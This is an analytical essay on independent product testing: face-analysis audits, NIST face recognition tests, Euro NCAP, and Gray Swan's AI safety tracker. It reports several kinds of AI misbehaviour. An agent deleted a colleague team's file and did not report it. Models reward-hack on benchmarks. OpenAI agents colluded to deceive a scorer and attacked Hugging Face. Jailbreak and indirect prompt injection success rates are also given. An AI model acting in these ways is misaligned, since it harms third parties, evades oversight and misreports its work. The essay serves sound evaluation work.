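Existing image sets contained too few darker-skinned people for a good comparison. In IJB-A, a US government set, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. So the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women and countries that differed widely in skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale. The researchers counted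 the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

The table shows the error rates for April and May 2017. Face++ is Megvii's product.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

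The choice of faces cannot explain gaps this large. The set included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the sampling error on IBM's 34.7% error rate for them is roughly six percentage points either way.

Photo quality was a more serious concern, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were still between 23.8% and 36.0%. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the comparison with them is imprecise. The researchers also note that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because the classifiers may have learned from too few examples of certain facial shapes or styles of appearance.

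Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's classifier did best. A competitor could have objected, although the researchers tested every classifier on the same portraits and had little room to favour one in the scoring.

### A baseline inside the test

Nobody had run this test before, so the overall error rates were as hard to judge as the first scores from any new benchmark. The rates for each group were much easier to interpret. IBM's classifier mislabelled only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, which showed that it could do the task well with this kind of portrait and gave a baseline for the other groups. Readers could see that its 34.7% error rate for darker-skinned women was bad without an earlier round or a reference system, especially since tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%.

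The overall rate also depends on who is in the image set. If IBM's classifier had made errors at the same rate in each group, but on a set with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would have been:

(4.4% × 34.7%) + (16.0% × 12.0%) + (20.2% × 7.1%) + (59.4% × 0.3%) ≈ 5.1%

This is less than half of the 12.1% in the actual test, though the classifier is the same. A company could therefore have reported a respectable average even though its product misclassified a third of darker-skinned women.

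Readers need each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups, because a classifier that mislabels 30% of every group has no gap. Comparing groups also requires a test that is equally difficult for each one, which readers cannot assume of AILuminate's English and Chinese versions.

### What changed after the companies were named

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February 2018. IBM took 66 days to release a new version of its software, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190.

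In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits, adding Amazon's Rekognition and a product from Kairos, a small face-recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Classifier | Named in the first audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
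| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The figures leave out faces that a program failed to detect, so a product that often missed darker faces would look better than it was.

In 2018, all three named companies had lower error rates than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos, but this is weak evidence that naming caused the difference. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. There were also only five companies, so even if naming had no effect, three companies picked at random would have had the lowest error rates one time in ten.

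The researchers chose the first three companies partly for their market share and public demonstrations. They added Amazon after reports that it was promoting face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem without being named in that audit, so it is a poor example of a company the audit did not reach.

IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they released their updates, which is better evidence that the audit mattered. But the companies learned of a fault privately and also received bad publicity, and either could have prompted the updates. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to send private results to many companies and publish the names of a randomly chosen half.

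The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the second audit used the same faces as the first. The researchers had not shared the images, but the paper named the six parliaments, so a company could have collected similar portraits and tuned its product to them. Testing on new faces would have shown how much of the gain carried over to other images, just as the old test showed how much of the gain carried over for Koretz and colleagues' third-graders.

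### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), replied the day after the second audit appeared. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* calls the research misleading and makes several objections.

One of Amazon's objections was that the researchers had tested an outdated version. Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, three months after the audit. This is a fair reason not to apply the 31.4% figure to the newer version, but the figure still described the product customers were using in August.

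Amazon had also run its own test of gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnicities. The sample was much larger than the audit's, and a 30-point gap would have been obvious. But AWS published no error rates, and it grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin type. "African American" covers a wide range of skin colours, which was one reason Buolamwini and Gebru had sorted people by skin type instead. Amazon's result may have differed from the audit's because its newer version was much better, because its images were easier, or both.

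Amazon also complained that the researchers had not reported a confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each answer a confidence score, and customers can ignore answers below a chosen level. The researchers accepted whichever label scored higher, however low the score. They later agreed that future audits should consider thresholds, and gave IBM as an example of how much they matter. On its own version of the test, IBM counted only answers with more than 99% confidence, and so reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the audit.

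A confidence threshold can lower the measured error rate by excluding difficult faces. Suppose a classifier mislabels 17 of 100 women, and its confidence is below 99% for 40 of the 100, including 15 of the 17 it mislabels. If a test excludes those 40 women, two errors remain among 60 faces, a rate of 3.3%. A buyer needs to know both that rate and that the product gave no usable answer for 40 of the 100 women.

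### Labelling a face and recognising it

Amazon's main objection was that the audit tested facial analysis, while the public argument was about facial recognition. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by the scientist who leads NIST's face tests, makes the same distinction. Recognition software identifies who is in an image, while analysis software works out something about the image, such as a person's age.

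Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. It can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The task can be one-to-one, as when a phone checks its owner's face, or one-to-many, as when police search a database for a suspect.

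A gender classifier's error rate cannot be converted into either of these rates. A program could label a woman as a man in every photo and still recognise her reliably, or get every person's gender right and still confuse one woman with another. Amazon was therefore right that the audit did not measure how often Rekognition would lead police to the wrong person. The researchers also warned against assuming that progress in gender classification meant progress in recognition.

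They also had good reason to suspect similar problems in recognition, since both kinds of software learn from collections of faces that may contain few darker-skinned women. Confirming this would take a test of recognition. Amazon said it had run one, comparing photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images, and had found no false positives at a 99% threshold. But a program that never declared a match would also have no false positives, and Amazon did not report false negatives, so readers could not tell how many correct matches the threshold had rejected.

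### The government test

NIST, which later ran the ARIA pilot, has tested face recognition since at least 2000. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test was voluntary. Developers sent in working software, and NIST ran it on photographs it kept secret.

Kaye's *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence* reports that the 2018 one-to-many test covered 127 algorithms from 45 developers. Microsoft took part and did well, while Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM stayed away. IBM had responded quickly when the Gender Shades audit named it, but being named evidently did not lead it to enter another test within the year.

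This test had earlier rounds to serve as a baseline, which a new safety benchmark lacks. The share of failed searches had fallen from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited the company's high ratings in a speech calling for a law that would require face recognition developers to allow outside testing. Such a law would do Microsoft little harm and could embarrass its competitors, though Smith may also have believed it was right.

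NIST then examined differences in accuracy between groups of people in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used about 18 million images of 8 million people. Most algorithms were more accurate for some groups than others. In one-to-one matching, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

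The differences between algorithms were just as important. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasises that differences between groups were "undetectable" in the most accurate algorithms. The association represents the industry and has an interest in saying so, but the point affects how to interpret Amazon's absence, because results from 99 other developers cannot show whether Rekognition resembled the best algorithms or the worst.

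NIST now publishes differences in error rates between demographic groups for each named algorithm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes one-to-many searches with eight groups, defined by sex and region of birth. For one algorithm, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

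Part of the gap may come from the makeup of the test database, which contains about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore has more chances to find a false match. If false matches come mainly from a person's own group, the difference in numbers would explain a factor of about 3.4, leaving a gap of roughly 60 times.

### Why Amazon stayed out

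Privacy SOS, a site that campaigns on surveillance, pointed out that Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for any of the first three parts of NIST's test. Amazon said that Rekognition "can't be 'downloaded'" for testing outside AWS, because it runs on a large online system with several models, databases and search tools. It said that testing one component separately would not show how the service worked for customers, but that it would welcome working with NIST on a way to test the online service.

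This explanation has some merit. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* says that developers have to adapt their software to NIST's programming interface and check it with a validation package. Adapting an online service could take considerable work, and the adapted version might differ from the product on sale. To test the service directly, NIST would have to send its secret photographs to Amazon's computers.

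This difficulty did not stop Microsoft, which also sells online services. Amazon could have submitted its core matching software with a warning that the full product might perform differently. NIST has said that it does not require source code, intellectual property or training data, which should reassure a company worried about trade secrets. But NIST was describing the test in general, not replying to Amazon, and Amazon did not give trade secrets as its reason for not taking part.

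Privacy SOS concluded that Amazon was protecting its reputation. That is possible, but there is no direct evidence of how Amazon expected to score. The company may have decided that entering was not worth the work. Singer's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased* reported that Amazon had marketed the technology aggressively to police departments and federal agencies for two years, so it evidently thought it could sell to them without a NIST result.

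Amazon announced in June 2020 that it would suspend police use of its face recognition for at least a year. Microsoft had done well in the NIST test, but it also said it would not let police use its technology until there was a federal law. Both announcements followed large protests over racial equality, which probably explain them better than the companies' test results do.

### Who takes part now

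Many more developers take part in NIST's face recognition tests than in 2018. An undated article, *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, counts more than 300 developers with software in at least one test. Neurotechnology, which enters the tests, reports 451 for one-to-one matching alone. The two counts may come from different dates and may include developers that have not submitted anything new for years, but both are more than three times the 99 developers in the 2019 study. Megvii, one of the companies in the first Gender Shades audit, was among the leading entrants in one-to-many tests in early 2026.

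Customers probably account for much of this growth. According to Biometric Update, a NIST evaluation is expected or explicitly required for many public and private contracts. Entry is also free, and developers can learn how they compare with competitors, which is otherwise hard to find out.

It is unclear whether Amazon has entered its face-matching software, Rekognition, in NIST's tests since 2019. Outsiders can test it either way, because anyone with an AWS account can send it photographs. The consulting firm Novetta did this in 2017 and found that Rekognition correctly identified about 90% of people in relatively small databases, according to Biometric Update's *Novetta whitepaper analyzes Amazon facial recognition service*. But outsiders don't have NIST's millions of secret photographs, and they can't compare their result with those of hundreds of competitors.

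Amazon has accepted independent testing of another part of Rekognition. In October 2023 the laboratory iBeta (2023) tested Rekognition's liveness check, which is meant to detect people impersonating someone else with a photo or mask. The laboratory ran the check on a phone connected to Amazon's online system, so it did not need a downloadable copy of the whole service. Outside experts can therefore test at least some of Amazon's face technology as customers use it, but the liveness test did not measure how often Rekognition mistakes one person for another.

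## Euro NCAP and Gray Swan: testing without asking for entries

The researchers who audited face-analysis products bought access to them instead of waiting for companies to enter them. Two larger testing programmes have worked in much the same way. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to publish safety results for leading AI models.

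A manufacturer cannot keep its product out of either programme by declining to enter. But Euro NCAP has had almost thirty years to compare its ratings with what happens on the road, while Gray Swan has only just published its first run.

### How Euro NCAP began

The British government's transport department started the programme, and the Swedish road authority, motoring organisations and consumer groups joined it. These backers, not the manufacturers, chose the first cars and paid for the tests.

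Euro NCAP's first results covered seven small cars. In the frontal test, part of the car's front hit a crushable barrier at 64 km/h, which imitates a head-on collision with another car. In the side test, a trolley ran into the driver's door. Dummies recorded the forces on the head, chest and other body parts, and Euro NCAP turned the readings into a rating of up to four stars. The Rover 100 got one star. Rover stopped making it within a year, although the design was already old.

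Even this first run had a better scientific basis than most AI safety benchmarks. Researchers had spent decades studying how much force the human body can withstand, so a high reading in a dummy's chest indicated a high risk of chest injury. A chatbot's rate of unsafe answers has no similar connection to harm.

Euro NCAP later added a fifth star and new tests, including some for automatic braking. Fiat's Punto got five stars in 2005, but a largely unchanged version got none in 2017. The car had not become more dangerous, but its new rating was relative to what manufacturers could achieve by then, as with AILuminate's moving reference system. Buyers therefore need to know the year of a rating to interpret it.

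Manufacturers began to advertise good ratings, and many now sponsor tests of their own new models. Sponsorship saves Euro NCAP part of the cost and helps a manufacturer get a rating close to a car's launch. It also ties the programme financially to the companies it rates. The main protection is that a sponsored car goes through the same tests as any other, under rules the sponsor doesn't control.

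The best evidence for Euro NCAP's star ratings comes from real accidents. Lie and Tingvall's *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002) studied two-car collisions in Sweden and found that cars with three or four stars protected their occupants better than cars with two stars or no rating.

Some cars have worse accidents than others, so researchers compare two cars in the same collision. Suppose that in 1,000 collisions between a higher-rated car and a lower-rated one, 35 drivers of the higher-rated cars and 50 drivers of the lower-rated cars are seriously injured. Both groups were in the same crashes, so the difference cannot come from one group driving faster or on more dangerous roads. It could still come from weight. The driver of the heavier car is usually hurt less, so researchers have to adjust for weight.

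### What Gray Swan tests

The home page of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run new models on them and publish the results under the models' names. The benchmarks cover subjects ranging from chemical and biological weapons to bias, data protection and sycophancy. Alongside the tracker, Gray Swan announced 12 new safety benchmarks it had developed with Nvidia.

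Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan hides the models' names during a competition and publishes them with the results. MLCommons, by contrast, knew which models it was testing in its trial rounds but kept the names from readers. Gray Swan's approach gives participants less opportunity to go easy on a favourite model, and buyers can still use the results.

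Gray Swan has results for 54 models on its chemical and biological safeguards benchmarks but only 20 on reward hacking. If the relevant models are the 78 with reports, coverage is 69% and 26% respectively. The 26% may understate how useful the reward hacking results are, since buyers care more about current models than old ones.

### The first reward-hacking results

Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example from the benchmark. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

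The table combines figures from Gray Swan's home page with others that Faisal reports. Lower rates are better.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
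| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

Gray Swan defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios, so each scenario contributes at most four percentage points. A model would score 0.8%, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Faisal is wrong to describe the scores as shares of scenarios, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario.

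Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal. At least some scenarios probably had several variants, because one variant per scenario would give 125 runs per model, and no whole number of cheating runs out of 125 gives 4.1%.

The error bars are wide, running from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just outside that range, but Neon's result is uncertain too, so these figures are weak evidence that Opus 5.5 cheats less than Neon. Comparing the two models scenario by scenario could be more precise because both faced the same tasks. Opus 5.5 clearly did better than Grok 4.7, even without such a comparison.

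Running the same scenarios more often would not remove all of this uncertainty. A model could score 4% by cheating every time in one scenario, or by cheating in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. In the first case, the score depends on whether Gray Swan happened to include that scenario, and a buyer who never gives the model that sort of task may have little to worry about. Faisal says Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and each of the 11 software environments, so a buyer can at least check whether the cheating is concentrated in one environment.

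CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures similar behaviour and gives a rough check on Gray Swan's results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Opus 5.5, nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. The next-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, had a rate of 39%, while Gemini had 75% and Grok 78%.

Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok in both tests, but the results for OpenAI may conflict. Any OpenAI model in the CheatBench ranking must have scored 39% or more, since only Opus 5.5 did better than that, whereas OpenAI's models took the first four places in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have reduced cheating in its newest models, the GPT-6.2 series, which came out only in November and may not have been in CheatBench. Or the two benchmarks may lead models to cheat in different ways. Running CheatBench on GPT-6.2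 Astra would help show which explanation is right.

### Can Gray Swan be independent of its customers?

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of which may appear in its public tables. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal. It also says it keeps editorial control of the results, as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article.

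The results for Nvidia are some evidence that these rules work. Nvidia helped to develop the 12 new benchmarks, yet Gray Swan ranked Nvidia's open models among the worst for reward hacking. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL also came last on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

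However, a bad result for one partner does not rule out favouritism towards another company. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models did best on reward hacking. There is no evidence that this affected the scores, but readers cannot repeat the test to check because Gray Swan keeps the test material private.

Gray Swan could also benefit commercially from a bad result. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Gray Swan sells whatever it added to that version, a large gap between the protected model's results and the ordinary model's would help advertise that product. The comparison may be accurate and useful to Nvidia's customers, but it would be more convincing if another organisation had run it.

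The same update added a credit to Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark. Outside help can improve a test, but a company that knows how a benchmark works can also prepare its models for it. Gray Swan could deal with this by stating beside each result whether the model's developer helped build the test and how much of it the developer had seen.

An outside auditor could check much of this without making the test material public. The auditor would rerun a random selection of scenarios on models from Gray Swan's customers, its partners and unconnected companies, then compare the results with the published ones. This would detect scores that had been recorded wrongly or changed, but it would not show whether Gray Swan had chosen fair scenarios.

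### What testing without consent solves

Google's results show why it helps if developers cannot choose which of their models are tested. Its models' reward-hacking rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%. In a voluntary test, Google could have entered only Gemini 4 Neon, and readers would not have known that another of its models cheated in most runs. Anthropic's rates also vary, from 4.1% for its two best models to 14.1% for Opus 5. A buyer who relied on a developer's general reputation to choose a model could therefore make a bad mistake.

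Testing without asking for entries also removes most reasons to stay out of a first run. A developer that fears an unpredictable score gains nothing by refusing, and one that scores low cannot withdraw as the health plans did. Kolter hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety, according to iAfrica's summary of the TechCrunch article. Euro NCAP's history makes this plausible, but car makers were competing for buyers who could see the stars in advertisements and showrooms. Gray Swan's first run is too recent to show whether buyers of AI models will take as much notice of its scores.

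A developer can still obstruct this kind of testing. Anyone can buy a car from a dealer, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can close an organiser's account or prohibit benchmarking in its terms. Tests of open models are harder to obstruct, because a developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

Comparing open and closed models raises a different problem, because a company that downloads an open model has to add its own filters. Kolter argues that such a company wants to know that the model has reasonable alignment built in by default. That is a good reason to test the model without filters. But a company that plans to add a filter needs a result for the model with that filter, and it may learn very little about that from Nemotron's 94.3%.

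### Scores without a pass mark

Gray Swan's home page gives each rate with the note "lower is better". A buyer can use the rates to compare models, but the page does not show which rate is low enough for a particular use. An agent that cheats in 4% of runs might be acceptable for drafting code that an engineer will check, but unacceptable for managing a hospital's records.

The number of attempts behind a rate matters as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the chemical safeguards benchmark is 1.4%, which is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt had the same chance and none affected the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be:

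P = 1 − (1 − 0.014)ⁿ

For 50 attempts, this gives about 51%, or about 95% with Gemini 4 Neon's score of 5.7%. These figures are probably too high because real attempts are not independent: a safeguard that stops one is likely to stop others like it. They still show that a reader should not take 1.4% as the chance that a determined person will succeed. InternetUA reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

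The same choice affects how far apart two models seem. Within 15 attempts, Nemotron's prompt-injection rate is 41 times Gemini 4 Argon's. Under the same simple assumption, the rates for a single attempt would be about 17% and 0.16%, making Nemotron's more than 100 times Gemini's. The gap looks smaller after 15 attempts because Nemotron's rate is already close to the 100% maximum.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a fixed threshold with its first results. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a ranking of how well four leading models' safeguards resist misuse, and a "Minimal Standard" that lists attacks a model should withstand. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard does not make a model secure, but failing it means people can break the model with publicly known techniques that other developers already defend against.

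This is easier to justify than a round number such as 0.1%, because another company has already shown that the defence is possible. The standard is still based on what the industry has achieved, not on how much harm a failure would cause.

Neither organisation has anything like the Swedish accident studies. Companies would need to record how often agents cheat or cause damage in ordinary work, and a study could then compare those records with the models' benchmark scores. It would also have to compare agents that had done similar jobs, just as Lie and Tingvall compared cars in the same collisions. Companies that use two models for identical tasks could supply the closest equivalent.

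One incident shows why such evidence would be valuable. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer, and agents from the group attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Four months later, OpenAI's newer models had the lowest reward-hacking rates in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have largely fixed the problem, or the test's 25 scenarios may not reproduce the conditions that led to the attack. Only records of how the new models behave in use can show which explanation is right.

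### Models that nobody can buy yet

Gray Swan can test a model without its developer's cooperation only once the model is on sale. Euro NCAP has a similar limit, but it matters less for cars because an unsold car cannot injure anyone on the road. An AI company may use a new model widely among its own staff for weeks before releasing it, and the July attack came from agents in a test, not from a product on sale.

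Cooperation can also reveal faults that customers would never see. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what the biosecurity organisation learned from testing the model with OpenAI's consent. OpenAI gave it access on 26 October, three weeks before the public release. SecureBio could test the complete product, a version without the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, and a version with no biological safeguards.

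On one test, an early version without the filters rarely refused dangerous requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused more often. The complete product refused every time because its other safeguards worked. An outsider testing only the complete product would therefore have missed that one layer of protection was hardly contributing. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

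SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Testing before release can prevent harm, while testing a product on sale can only reveal a danger that customers already face. But the developer decides who gets access, to which versions and for how long, and a developer with a worse model could decide not to invite anyone. Pre-release testing is therefore better for finding and fixing faults, and testing without asking is better for comparing companies that would not all agree to take part.

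### Changes after the test

A crash-tested car stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but a developer can change a model behind an online interface overnight. It can adjust a filter or replace the model itself and keep the same name, so the published score describes a version that has been replaced. The change may be an improvement, as Amazon said of its face-analysis software after the second audit, or it may make the model less safe.

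Gray Swan puts a measurement date on its charts, so readers can see how old a result is. To find out whether the model has changed since then, Gray Swan would have to test it again, and small changes would be hard to detect. If Opus 5.5's measured rate of reward hacking rose from 4% to 6%, the new result would still be well within the error bars of the first. An organiser could detect a smaller change by repeating the same scenarios many times, because it would be comparing the model with itself on identical tasks.

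Repeated testing makes it harder to keep the test secret. Gray Swan keeps its test material private to stop it from getting into training data, but to test a closed model, it has to send that material to the developer's computers. The developer could store it, and each retest gives the developer another chance to recognise it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company keeps a promise not to train on customers' data. Replacing some scenarios in each round would limit how much of the test is exposed, and keeping the rest would let readers compare new results with old ones. Gray Swan can avoid the problem with an open model by running it on its own computers, so that the developer never sees the questions.
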